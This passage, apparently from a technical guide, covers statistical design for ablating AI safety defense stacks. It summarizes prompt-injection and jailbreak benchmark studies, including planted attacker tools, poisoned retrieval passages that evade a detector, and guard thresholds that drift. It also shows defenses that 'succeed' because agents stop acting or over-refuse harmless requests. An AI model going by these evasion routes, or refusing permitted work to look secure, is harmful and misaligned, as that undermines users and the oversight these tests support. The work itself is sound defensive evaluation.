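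The experiment supports testing a small fraction of the combinations to find components with large effects. It was much less successful at finding small improvements, which a team working on a mature stack is usually looking for. Both this experiment and the one by Lauziere and colleagues measured answer accuracy, not safety, so neither shows how often large interactions occur between safeguards.

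### A staged plan for eight components

Stat-Ease's *Fractional Factorial with Foldover*, a software tutorial, advises against one comprehensive experiment at the start and recommends a sequence of smaller ones, each planned from the results of the last. For a stack of eight components, the sequence could look like this:

| Stage | Configurations | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 16 | Main effects, separate from two-way interactions |
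| Fold over one component | 16 | That component's seven two-way interactions |
| Full factorial on three survivors | 8 | Their effects with the other five fixed |
| Confirm | 2 | Whether the chosen configuration beats the current one |

This takes 42 configurations instead of 256. Before starting, the team should treat components that cannot run without each other as a single component, because an invalid configuration would break the balance that the method relies on. It should run the configurations in random order and send both attacks and harmless requests through each one.

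The experiment also needs a check for changes over time. NIST recommends repeating a standard setting three to five times, including at the beginning and end of the experiment. For a defense stack, the standard setting could be the configuration currently in use. If its attack success rate changes during the experiment, something other than the components has changed.

The screening stage uses NIST's 16-configuration design for eight factors, which has resolution IV, so main effects are not confounded with two-way interactions. A 12-configuration Plackett-Burman design would need its fold-over to achieve the same, bringing the total to 24 configurations. In the 16-configuration design, the 28 two-way interactions fall into seven groups of four, and the team can estimate only the combined effect of each group.

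If one of the groups has a large effect, the team folds over a component that might be responsible, which means reversing that component's column. This gives 16 new configurations and separates the component's interactions from the rest. Reversing all eight columns would only produce the same 16 configurations again. The team should fold over before discarding any component in that group. A screen based on main effects alone might have dropped the control room advisor, for example, despite its large interaction with the scenario.

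If three components remain, screening has already covered all eight of their combinations, because any three columns of the screening design contain every pattern of signs equally often, as Yu and colleagues explain. However, the other five components were also switching on and off during screening. The full factorial fixes those five at their intended settings, so it measures the effects of the remaining three in the stack to be deployed.

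The final comparison needs attacks that were not used in the earlier stages, because the configuration with the lowest ASR out of 40 probably owes some of its lead to luck on the attacks used to select it. The team should write down the ASR it expects before running the test. A large gap between the expected and measured ASR would suggest that the team was wrong to assume some interaction was negligible.

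## Noise and the number of runs needed

A gap between the ASR a team expected and the ASR it measured means little unless it is larger than chance alone would produce. The same is true of a gap between two configurations. At least five things can make two measurements of the same stack differ:

| Source | What changes | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | Another sample of attacks would be easier or harder | More independent prompts, and the same prompts in every configuration |
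| Generation | The model answers the same prompt differently | More prompts or repeats |
| Judge | A different judge, or the same one on another day, scores an answer differently | Several judges, and a sample that people check |
| Served model | The provider updates the model or moves it to other hardware | Running the configurations side by side |
| Test harness | A detail such as the order of tools in a list | Randomizing the detail and averaging |

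The first source of noise matters only if the team's claim extends beyond the attacks it tested, as it does when the team credits a filter with making an assistant safer. A team that replays a list of past incidents may care only about that list. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's announcement of that work, *New Report*, points out that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

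Variation from generation depends heavily on the system. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran three models ten times each on 150 tool-calling tasks at temperature zero, and at most 2.7% of the tasks ever changed result. But in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) repeated attacks on agents through commercial interfaces, and identical reruns changed 13.8% of the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. A team can measure its own variation by running its current configuration twice.

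Chen and colleagues also reworded the requests without changing their meaning, and report that this caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning the original requests. The ratio is misleading because it divides the spread of results on single tasks by the spread of an average over 150 tasks. On a common scale, rewording caused roughly 1 to 5 times as much variation. It changed up to about 4% of individual results, but most of the changes canceled out, and no model's accuracy moved by more than two points. Still, a team that removes a paragraph of safety instructions might also test a harmless paragraph in its place, since any change of wording can change some results.

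### More prompts or more repeats

Suppose a team runs M attack prompts K times each in two configurations. The variance of the measured difference in ASR is:

Variance = [V + (W₁ + W₂) / K] / M

V is the variance of the component's true effect across prompts. W₁ and W₂ measure the randomness of generation in the two configurations. Each is the average of p(1 − p) over all prompts, where p is the probability that a prompt succeeds in that configuration. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula in this form.

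Repeats reduce only the second term, while new prompts reduce both. With a total of N = M × K attempts per configuration, the variance is (K × V + W₁ + W₂) / N, so for a fixed N it is smallest when K is 1. In one of Miller's examples, raising the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 on a 198-question test lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Collecting one answer to each of 1,980 questions instead would lower it to 4.2 points.

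Repeats become worthwhile when new prompts are scarce or expensive. If obtaining a prompt costs C times as much as running it once in each configuration, the best number of repeats is √(C(W₁ + W₂)/V). A handwritten attack might cost 100 times as much as that pair of runs. If generation noise (W₁ + W₂) is four times the variation between prompts (V), the team should run each attack about 20 times in each configuration.

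That ratio is realistic for some tests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares models in pairs across many benchmarks and reports that generation usually contributes more noise to a paired difference than the choice of questions does. On one set of mathematics problems, the standard error from generation was typically more than twice that from the questions, which makes its variance more than four times as large. However, all of Wang's data come from tests of whether answers are correct, and some safeguards behave differently. A list of banned phrases either always blocks a given text or never does, so repeating a prompt mostly yields the same verdict.

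### A fall from 10% to 7%

Suppose a component is expected to lower the ASR from 10% to 7%. The team accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the 5% significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power). The number of independent attempts it needs in each configuration is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0651) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,350

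The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. A component that stops the same share of attacks is much harder to detect in a system that already resists most of them:

| ASR without the component | ASR with it | Attempts per configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 240 |
| 20% | 14% | 610 |
| 10% | 7% | 1,350 |
| 5% | 3.5% | 2,800 |
| 1% | 0.7% | 14,700 |

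Testing three such components one at a time against the bare system takes four configurations and about 5,400 attempts. A full factorial design uses every attempt to estimate every main effect, so it reaches the same precision with about 2,700 attempts, or 340 for each of its eight configurations. The estimate of a component's effect under any single setting of the other two is much less certain, with a standard error of about 2 points.

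The saving assumes the average effect is still 3 points, and it usually won't be. If each component stops 30% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the main effect of each is only 2.2 points, because the other two leave it fewer attacks to stop. Detecting 2.2 points takes about 3,800 attempts in total, still fewer than 5,400.

The advantage disappears when the other components are stronger. If the other two each stop 80% of attacks, the first component's main effect falls to 1.1 points, and the factorial needs about 7,700 attempts to detect it. Removing that component from the full stack would raise the ASR from 0.28% to 0.4%, and detecting this would take about 37,000 attempts in each of the two configurations. A team with a mature stack may have to either accept that it cannot measure such an effect, or use harder attacks that get through more often and limit its claim to those attacks.

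These formulas also rely on the normal distribution, which fits badly when successes are rare. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the usual error bar has zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for small tests. After 0 successes in 100 attempts, the Wilson interval for the ASR runs from 0% to 3.7%. In the paper's simulations of paired comparisons with few questions, only the Bayesian intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

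### Using the same attacks in both configurations

The figure of 1,350 assumes that the two configurations face unrelated attacks. If they face the same ones, the team can compare results attack by attack, which largely cancels out differences in difficulty between attacks.

McNemar's test compares results with and without a component on the same attacks, when each attack either succeeds or fails. It excludes attacks that had the same result in both configurations and counts the rest in two groups: those that succeeded only without the component and those that succeeded only with it. If the component had no effect, each changed result would be equally likely to fall into either group.

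The saving depends on how many results change in the wrong direction. All three rows below describe a fall from 10% to 7%.

| Succeeded only without the component | Succeeded only with it | Attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 250 |
| 5% | 2% | 600 |
| 9.3% | 6.3% | 1,350 |

In the last row, the two configurations' results are unrelated, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of attacks needed. The first row describes a filter whose only effect is to block. With 250 attacks, though, the test would depend on just seven or eight changed results, so a cautious team would run more attacks.

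Pairing works better when results are also averaged over repeated runs. For a coding benchmark of 164 problems, Wang estimates that the smallest difference an ordinary comparison can detect is about 11 points. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Pairing is not possible when an attacker writes new attacks for each configuration, and the new attacks add another source of variation.

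### The order of a tool list

Some noise comes from details that people don't usually consider part of the test. Bounite and Iklassov studied Agent Security Bench, a set of 400 cases in which an agent has two ordinary tools and one planted by an attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the planted tool.

The benchmark's software stores the tool names in a Python set, a data structure with no fixed order. Their order depends on a number called the hash seed, which Python picks anew each time the program starts unless someone fixes it. With the same seed on the same server, each of seven open-weight agents gave the same 400 results every time. A different seed changed up to 17% of the results for one agent, Llama-3.1-8B, but its ASR moved by no more than 5 points because many of the changes canceled out.

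Fixing the order of the tool list makes the results repeatable but can bias them. The ASR for Llama-3.1-8B was 48.2% when the researchers sorted the list alphabetically and 29.5% when they reversed it. The planted tools' names all begin with a capital letter, and the ordinary tools' names are in lower case. Computers sort capitals first, which put the attacker's tool at the top of the list, and some agents favor whatever comes first. More attack prompts would not have removed this bias, because the sorting rule pushed most of the affected results in the same direction.

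Bounite and Iklassov propose a margin for deciding whether to credit an effect to a defense. The evaluator runs each configuration under two seeds and counts the results that differ between the seeds. The margin is the share that differed without the defense plus the share that differed with it. The defense gets credit only if its measured effect is larger than the margin under both seeds.

The sandwich defense repeats the user's task after every tool result. Changing the seed changed 59 of Llama-3.1-8B's 400 results without the defense and 44 with it, so the margin was 103/400, or 25.8 points. The defense lowered the ASR by 4.5 points under one seed and 1.8 under the other, both less than the margin, so it got no credit. For another agent, Mistral-Nemo-12B, a warning wrapped around the task passed because it lowered the ASR by 26.2 and 25.1 points against a margin of 6.2. However, many of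 the stopped attacks failed only because the agent stopped using tools.

The margin assumes that every result that could change would change against the defense. This makes sense if someone with an interest in the outcome may have chosen the seed, but it is far too strict for testing whether a defense works. The sandwich defense got no credit on Qwen3-32B, even though the ASR fell by 18.5 and 16.0 points and that agent's ASR had varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds.

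Evaluators can also average over the order of the tools. For each run, they draw a random key that shuffles the tools separately in every case. After several runs with and without the defense, they compare the difference in average ASR with the differences produced by every possible relabeling of the runs. With six runs of each kind, there are 924 possible labelings. If only the actual labeling and the one that swaps the two labels give a difference that large, the p-value is 2/924, or about 0.002.

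To measure the power of these tests, Bounite and Iklassov took twelve undefended runs of Llama-3.1-8B, randomly split them into two groups of six, and made a random set of cases fail in one group. They repeated this 2,000 times for each effect size. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each test reported an effect.

| Test | No effect | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
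| McNemar, one run per group | 0.0 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 69.2 | 100 |
| Relabeling, six runs per group | 4.5 | 74.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Margin, six runs per group | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The relabeling test found every planted three-point effect, while McNemar's test found fewer than a third of them. Most of this gain comes from extra runs, because the relabeling test used six times as many attempts. McNemar's test on 2,400 independent attacks would have found a three-point effect about 95% of the time, according to the arithmetic for paired attacks. The relabeling test is still the better choice for a team that has only 400 cases.

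Using the same keys with and without the defense gives both conditions the same tool orders as well as the same attacks. In a test that Bounite and Iklassov specified in advance, the sandwich defense lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ASR under each of eight new keys, by 4.8 points on average (p = 0.016 after correction for two comparisons). The sandwich defense therefore does work on this agent, although it had failed the margin test, but confirming this took 6,400 attempts.

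The order of evidence can also matter inside the defense stack. Bounite and Iklassov asked seven language models to allow, block or escalate 98 proposed tool calls, and shuffled the evidence without changing its content. Six of the models changed their decisions on 17% to 91% of the calls. A team that ablates such a component should also shuffle its inputs.

### Near-copies count for less

Attack sets often contain many variants of a few templates, and variants of one template are not independent attacks. The usual correction is the design effect:

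Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of variants per template, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two variants of the same template. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent attempts.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with school mathematics problems. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points on 100 problems from ten templates. The correlation between results on problems from the same template was 0.74. If results on the variants in Ramakrishnan and Balaji's set of 847 cases from 200 templates were as strongly correlated, that set would give as much information as about 250 independent attacks. In a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the changes in result. It may well be weaker, and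 a team can estimate it from earlier runs.

The analysis should treat the template as the unit, for example by resampling whole templates to estimate the error. Resampling works poorly with few templates. With ten, Qiu's 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time.

Test cases that share a setting cause the same problem. The 400 cases in Agent Security Bench come from only ten scenarios, such as a financial or a medical adviser. Sorting the tool list raised Mistral-Nemo-12B's attack success rate by 6.6 points, which is highly significant if the cases are independent (p = 0.0002). When Bounite and Iklassov used the scenario as the unit of analysis instead, the p-value was 0.41.

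### Blocking, and parts that are slow to change

A block is a group of runs that share conditions, such as the same hour or server. If the team runs every configuration within each block, in random order, anything that raises or lowers the whole block's ASR cancels out when the configurations are compared. With a commercial model, a simple way to do this is to send each attack to all the configurations before sending the next.

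Run conditions can greatly affect results. On another benchmark, Bounite and Iklassov found that two copies of the same model server, with identical settings and the same seed, produced different results in 116 of 397 cases. To guard against a related risk, Chen and colleagues had their software stop the experiment if the provider reported a different model version.

A block may be too small to hold every configuration. With three components, the team can split the eight configurations into two blocks of four, one for each sign of the three-way interaction. This aliases the difference between the blocks with that interaction, which is usually the effect whose loss matters least. For less regular data, *mixed models* estimate a separate offset for each block. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, an article on military testing, describes using them to account for day-to-day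 changes in a system's performance.

Some components are too slow to change for every attack. A team can move a threshold in seconds, but retraining a classifier may take days. The usual solution is a split-plot design, in which the team trains several classifiers on the old data and several on the new, then tests every threshold on each classifier.

The team tests every threshold on the same trained classifiers, so differences between training runs largely cancel out when it compares thresholds, but not when it compares the old training data with the new. Suppose that retraining on the same data changes the attack success rate with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the team trains three classifiers on each dataset. The standard error of the difference between datasets is then at least √(2 × 2² / 3), or 1.6 points, however many attacks the team runs. With only six classifiers, the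 difference has to exceed about 4.5 points to be significant at the 5% level.

A team that trains only one classifier of each kind cannot estimate this error. Testing them on ten thousand attacks would compare those two classifiers precisely, but it would not show whether the new data or a lucky training run made the difference. Wang found that on one benchmark, models that differed only in their training seed showed significant differences more often than chance would predict.

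### When the judge is wrong

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models classify 141 answers as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats. Disagreement between judges over individual answers made up 43.9% of the variance, while wording and temperature each made up less than 5%. Messing estimates that relying on one judge instead of three would roughly double the variance. Using three judges and three wordings without repeats would cut the standard error by 49% but take nine times as many calls as the simplest design. The full experiment took 360 times as many and reduced the error only slightly further.

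More judges reduce the noise, but they can all make the same mistakes. Suppose the judge recognizes a share s of the attacks that really succeed and wrongly reports success for a share f of those that fail. Then:

Measured ASR = f + (s − f) × true ASR

Measured difference = (s − f) × true difference

With a judge at s = 90% and f = 5%, a true fall from 10% to 7% would be measured as a fall from 13.5% to 11.0%. The difference shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.55 and the results become noisier, so the number of attempts needed per configuration rises from about 1,350 to 2,600.

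This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate in both configurations. A component can break that assumption by changing the style of the answers. Say the true ASR stays at 10%, but new safety instructions make refusals more explicit, and the judge's false alarm rate falls from 5% to 2%. The measured ASR drops from 13.5% to 10.8%, and the instructions appear to have stopped attacks when they have only made failed attacks easier for the judge to recognize. To guard against this, people should check a random sample of the judge's verdicts in each configuration, without knowing which configuration produced each answer.

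The attack set can contain a similar error. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported an ASR above 80% for prompts about political activities, the highest of any category. They argue that the figure is misleading because these prompts did not properly represent harmful requests. An answer to a harmless prompt is not a successful attack, and a safeguard that prevents it has produced a false positive.

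### Testing many effects

A team that tests three useless components at the 5% level has about a 14% chance of finding at least one significant effect, if the tests are independent. Ten components have 55 main effects and two-way interactions in total, and a team that tests them all at the same level should expect two or three significant results even if none of the effects is real.

Holm's method, which Bounite and Iklassov use, limits the chance of any false finding to 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on, and the analyst stops at the first one that fails. Planning for the strictest threshold raises the 1,350 attempts per configuration to about 1,800 for three components and 2,300 for ten. A team can reduce the number of attempts by naming, before the experiment, the few effects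 that matter and treating any others as hypotheses to test later. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, implements the standard methods for analyzing evaluation results, including clustered errors and corrections for multiple tests.

Checking the results every day and stopping as soon as they look significant is also a form of multiple testing. Yu and colleagues propose a method that lets a team check at any time and end an experiment early when the components' effects are too small to matter. After each batch, the team calculates an e-value, a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the effects are large enough to matter. The team multiplies the e-values of successive batches and stops when the product reaches 20. If the effects do matter, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The method assumes normally distributed errors, so a team with a low ASR would need large batches.

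## Thresholds, refusals and comparison at equal cost

Even a drop in attack success rate that is far too large to be noise may not mean that a detector has improved, because blocking more of everything also lowers the rate. Before crediting a component, a team needs to know how many more harmless requests the stack now blocks and how many ordinary tasks it no longer finishes.

### One detector at two thresholds

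Suppose a filter scores every request and blocks those above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution, and the scores of attacks follow another with the same standard deviation and a mean two standard deviations higher.

A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless center blocks 1% of harmless requests and misses 63% of attacks. Lowering it to 1.64 blocks 5% and misses 36%. If 40% of attacks would succeed without the filter, and the filter misses those attacks as often as the others, the lower threshold reduces the attack success rate (ASR) from 25% to 14%. If an experiment recorded only the ASR, the filter would seem much better, even though it still gives every request the same score.

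What has changed is the operating point: the threshold at which a detector runs, with the detection rate and FPR that result. For two such curves, the relation is:

Share of attacks missed = Φ(z − d)

Here d is the distance between the centers, z is how far the threshold is above the harmless center, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. To miss only 36% of attacks while still blocking 1% of harmless requests, the filter would need a d of about 2.7 instead of 2.

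| FPR | Attacks missed, separation 2 | Attacks missed, separation 2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% | 65% |
| 1% | 63% | 35% |
| 5% | 36% | 15% |
| 10% | 24% | 8% |

The same effect occurs in real detectors. In *GuardNet* (2026), changing only the threshold raised a detector's F1 score from 0.77 to 0.92. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

Many published ablations don't separate a component's effect from the effect of its threshold. In Ahmed and colleagues' customer-support chatbot, the output layer had the largest effect when tested alone, but it also blocked 6.7% of harmless questions, about five times as many as the context layer. Some of its lead may come from a stricter threshold, and the published figures aren't enough to determine how much.

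### Matching the false positive rate

The usual remedy is to adjust each configuration until the whole stack blocks the same share of harmless requests before comparing ASRs. The team should set the thresholds on one sample of harmless traffic and check the FPR on another. In *SALLIE* (2026), a threshold chosen to keep the FPR at or below 0.1% on validation data produced an FPR of 6% on the test set.

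A detector's measured performance also depends on which harmless prompts are used to set its threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal signals. They set thresholds to block 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. At those thresholds, one detector, MTK, blocked between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the model it protected. With Llama 2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve families when the threshold was set on the curated instructions, but 57.0% when it was set on real users' prompts.

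Matching also has to be precise. For one family of attacks on Llama 2, detection jumped from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. With the 500 harmless prompts in that test, each FPR has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so two configurations that both appear to have a 5% FPR could lie on opposite sides of the jump. The relative error of an FPR is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of false positives. Measuring an FPR of 1% to within a tenth of its value therefore takes about 100 false positives, or 10,000 harmless requests.

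A team can instead report the whole trade-off curve, the detection rate at every FPR. If a filter only blocks, the team can draw the curve from scores saved in a single pass. A configuration whose curve is higher everywhere is better at any threshold. If two curves cross, the choice depends on how many false positives are acceptable for the product.

Papers often reduce the curve to the area under it (AUROC), which is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless request. AUROC can be high even when a detector misses many attacks at a low FPR, the part of the curve that matters most. The internal detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had average AUROCs of up to 0.962, but at an FPR of 1% none caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

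A filter's operating point can shift even at a fixed threshold if another part of the system changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals, and kept the classifiers and their thresholds fixed while updating the model. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so checking it would have missed the problem. An ablation that swaps the model but keeps the same filter and threshold can therefore wrongly attribute blocked attacks to the new model, when the filter blocked them only because it now flags more inputs overall.

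Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase. But the stored prompts have to be free of attacks. When the researchers hid ten high-scoring attacks among 1,000 of them, the reset detector flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The ten attacks had the highest scores in that sample, so a threshold set to flag 1% of it flagged only them.

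Once the false positive rates match, a difference in detection reflects the detector, but it still depends on the attacks. In another experiment, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 1,600 reference examples with examples resembling one attack family and reset the threshold each time. With Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, detection fell for both the targeted family and the other eleven, whose average dropped from 47.2% to 9.5%.

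The amount of attack material can matter just as much. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested a detector for assistants that answer from retrieved documents, which flags unusual gaps between the passages' relevance scores. At a nominal FPR of 1%, it intercepted 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage and none of 96 that used five. The five planted passages filled all five places in the assistant's context, which presumably left no ordinary passage to contrast with them.

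### Several thresholds, one budget

A stack's false positive rate (FPR) can be as high as the sum of its filters' FPRs, but no higher, so a limit on the stack's FPR can be met by dividing it among the filters. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that raises an alarm if any of three signals exceeds its own threshold. With each signal at an FPR of 5%, the combined FPR was about 14%, close to the 14.3% expected if the signals were independent. Limiting each signal to a third of 5% would keep the combined FPR at or below 5%.

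This affects how much credit to give an added filter. Suppose a team has the filter from the first example, at an FPR of 1%, and adds an equally good one whose errors are independent. If the second filter also runs at 1%, the share of attacks missed falls from 63% to 39%, but the stack now blocks 2% of harmless requests. The table shows the result if the stack's total FPR stays at 1%.

| Design, with a total FPR of 1% | Attacks missed |
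|---|---|
| One filter | 63% |
| Two filters, either of which can block | 51% |
| Two filters, blocking on their average score | 31% |

When both setups refuse harmless requests at the same rate, the second filter adds about 11 points instead of 23 if either filter can block. It adds 32 if the team averages the two filters' scores, because two moderate scores can then trigger a block together. The rule for combining the filters may matter more than the decision to add the second one.

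If the team removes a filter and leaves the other thresholds unchanged, it learns what would happen if that filter failed. To learn whether the filter is worth having, it should make the remaining filters stricter until the stack produces as many false positives as it did before the removal.

An equal split of the false-positive budget between filters is rarely best. The team should loosen whichever filter produces the most false positives per attack stopped and tighten the other, until allowing one more false positive would stop the same number of attacks in either. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried combinations of thresholds for an input and an output classifier, and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while the whole system stayed within false-positive limits on three kinds of harmless traffic. *CascadeFilter* (2026) points out that choosing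 thresholds jointly is even more important where one filter determines what the next one receives.

### Why a threshold needs three levels

The factorial designs described earlier give each component two levels. This suits a part that is either on or off, but a threshold can take many values, and a straight line fits any two points. Suppose a team wants to minimize the sum of two error rates, the share of harmless requests blocked and the share of attacks missed. For the filter with a separation of 2:

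| Threshold above the harmless center | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks missed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 52.3 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 31.7 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 52.3 |

If the experiment had only the top and bottom rows, the threshold would appear to have no effect. The middle row shows that the relationship is curved, because its result is far from the average of the other two. NIST's *Response surface designs* describes this comparison as a check for curvature.

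With several thresholds, one run at the middle of all of them can detect curvature but can't show which threshold causes it. For that, as JMP explains, each threshold needs at least three levels of its own. The team can then fit a response surface, an equation with squared terms. For two thresholds x₁ and x₂:

Response = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂ + b₁₁x₁² + b₂₂x₂²

Testing every combination of three levels takes 9 configurations for two thresholds and 81 for four. A central composite design needs fewer configurations for four thresholds. According to JMP's *Central Composite Design*, it combines the usual high and low settings with axial points, which move one factor at a time away from the center, and center points. Four thresholds therefore take 16 + 8 + 1 = 25 configurations, plus any repeats of the center. The design works only for continuous settings, so a team would have to repeat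 it for each on-or-off component.

A smooth surface is also only an approximation. It would poorly fit a detector like MTK, which went from catching a ninth of one attack family to catching all of it within about two points of FPR. When a team can recompute results for every threshold from saved scores, it should do that instead. Response surfaces are most useful when moving a threshold changes what happens later, for example because the model answers a blocked request differently.

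### When the system stops working

Attack success rate (ASR) does not measure how many requests a defense blocks or whether the system still does useful work. Most attacks will fail against a system that answers nothing or does nothing.

The building-regulations assistant studied by He is an extreme case. He had registered that a defense would count as successful if it reduced the ASR to no more than half the undefended 15.7%. Six of the seven defended configurations met this criterion, but four of the six did so through the generation check's refusals, described earlier. On unattacked questions, accuracy was 89.7% without any defense and 58 to 74 points lower with these four configurations. The retrieval filter alone lowered the ASR to 2.3% without refusing any attacked questions.

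With all three layers on, the assistant refused about 80% of attacked questions and withheld 73% of its answers to clean ones. These rates correspond to a separation of only about 0.2 between the two bell curves. In the main experiment, the check withheld answers only because it could not confirm them, never because it found that a source contradicted them.

The test could not show whether the retrieval filter's protection makes the assistant less useful, because every genuine document was on the filter's approved list and none could be blocked by mistake. He later added a real amendment to the regulations that was not on the list, and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The assistant answered 17 correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was on the list. The filter had removed the amendment's passages as designed, but the information still reached the model through the graph of extracted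 facts, the same route that some of the planted claims had used. A harmless test set should include the requests and documents that a safeguard is most likely to block by mistake.

An agent can fail silently by not acting, because an agent that calls no tools counts as perfectly secure on the planted-tool benchmark that Bounite and Iklassov studied. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore the share of cases in which the agent acts, multiplied by the ASR in those cases. Of the two defenses in the table, one puts a warning around the task and the other uses delimiters to mark off the user's instructions.

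| Agent and defense | Cases in which the agent acts | ASR when it acts | Overall ASR (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, warning | 94.6% → 40.8% | 32.8% → 11.9% | 31.0% → 4.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, delimiters | 80.8% → 44.2% | 24.5% → 26.0% | 19.8% → 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, delimiters | 50.2% → 82.5% | 19.4% → 33.6% | 9.7% → 27.7% |

On Qwen3.5-9B, the entire gain came from the agent not acting. On Mistral-Nemo-12B, 76 of the 110 attacks that the warning stopped (69%) ended without any tool call. The ASR also fell in the cases where the agent still acted, but this drop is weaker evidence than it looks. The agent acted in different cases with and without the warning, and those where it still acted after the warning may have been harder to attack. It would be fairer to compare only the cases where the agent acts both with and without the warning.

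Checking whether the agent still completes its ordinary tasks can reveal the problem. The same warning cut Llama-3.1-8B's task success from 50.5% to 17.0%. But Mistral-Nemo-12B, the agent whose activity fell most, completed only 2.3% of its tasks with or without the warning, so the check would have shown no loss.

Software errors can have the same effect. In four runs that Bounite and Iklassov accidentally launched with the wrong client, the model's server rejected all 400 requests, and the benchmark reported an ASR of 0%. A partial failure is harder to notice. With delimiters on Mistral-Nemo-12B, the server rejected 64 to 71 of the 400 cases, and the ASR was 30.0%, almost the same as the 30.5% without a defense. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, delimiters raised the ASR from 30.3% to 35.6%. An evaluator should count cases the server rejects as missing results and report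 how many there are.

### Failures that a defense adds

A defense can also cause the outcome it is meant to prevent. Dahal and Xiong compared answers to the same questions with and without planted passages, each with and without a defense. One of the defenses, TrustRAG, filters out suspicious passages and tries to resolve conflicts between the remaining passages and information from the model's training. On 100 questions with one planted passage each, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 responses without TrustRAG and in 60 with it. TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others.

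The researchers then read all 40 changed responses. Sixteen of the 20 removals were genuine, but only 6 of the 20 introductions were, because in the other 14 the assistant mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it. Using a language model to judge whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer, they counted 35 endorsements without TrustRAG and 11 with it. TrustRAG therefore seems to help, an effect that the simple search for matching words had hidden. Whether it keeps the assistant useful is unclear, because the judge could not classify 147 of 200 responses to clean questions as correct or incorrect.

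The same experiment shows how an interaction can be mistaken for protection. By word matching, the planted passages raised the count of bad answers from 17 to 60 without TrustRAG, an increase of 43, and from 29 to 60 with it, an increase of 31. TrustRAG prevented no bad answers on balance, and the increase was smaller only because the clean responses were worse with it. An analyst who compared only the increases would wrongly credit it with preventing 12.

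An attack test does not measure other side effects. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) examined 32 models that developers had altered to reduce one risk, such as harmful content, social bias or leaks of private data. They measured nine risks, including the refusal of harmless questions. Of 166 measurements of risks that the defense did not target, 77.1% changed significantly, and most of those got worse. Some more than doubled, although a relative change can look large when the original risk is small. Stronger tests, such as attempts to extract private data, sometimes revealed increases that plain questions missed.

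All of these defenses changed the model itself, so the 77.1% figure is weak evidence about filters around a model, which leave its behavior unchanged on requests they don't block. For a stack that includes safety training, the figure is a good reason to test more than the targeted risk.

### What Anthropic's classifier comparisons identify

Anthropic has published both attack and refusal figures for its Constitutional Classifiers. These filters are trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules in the main experiments concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

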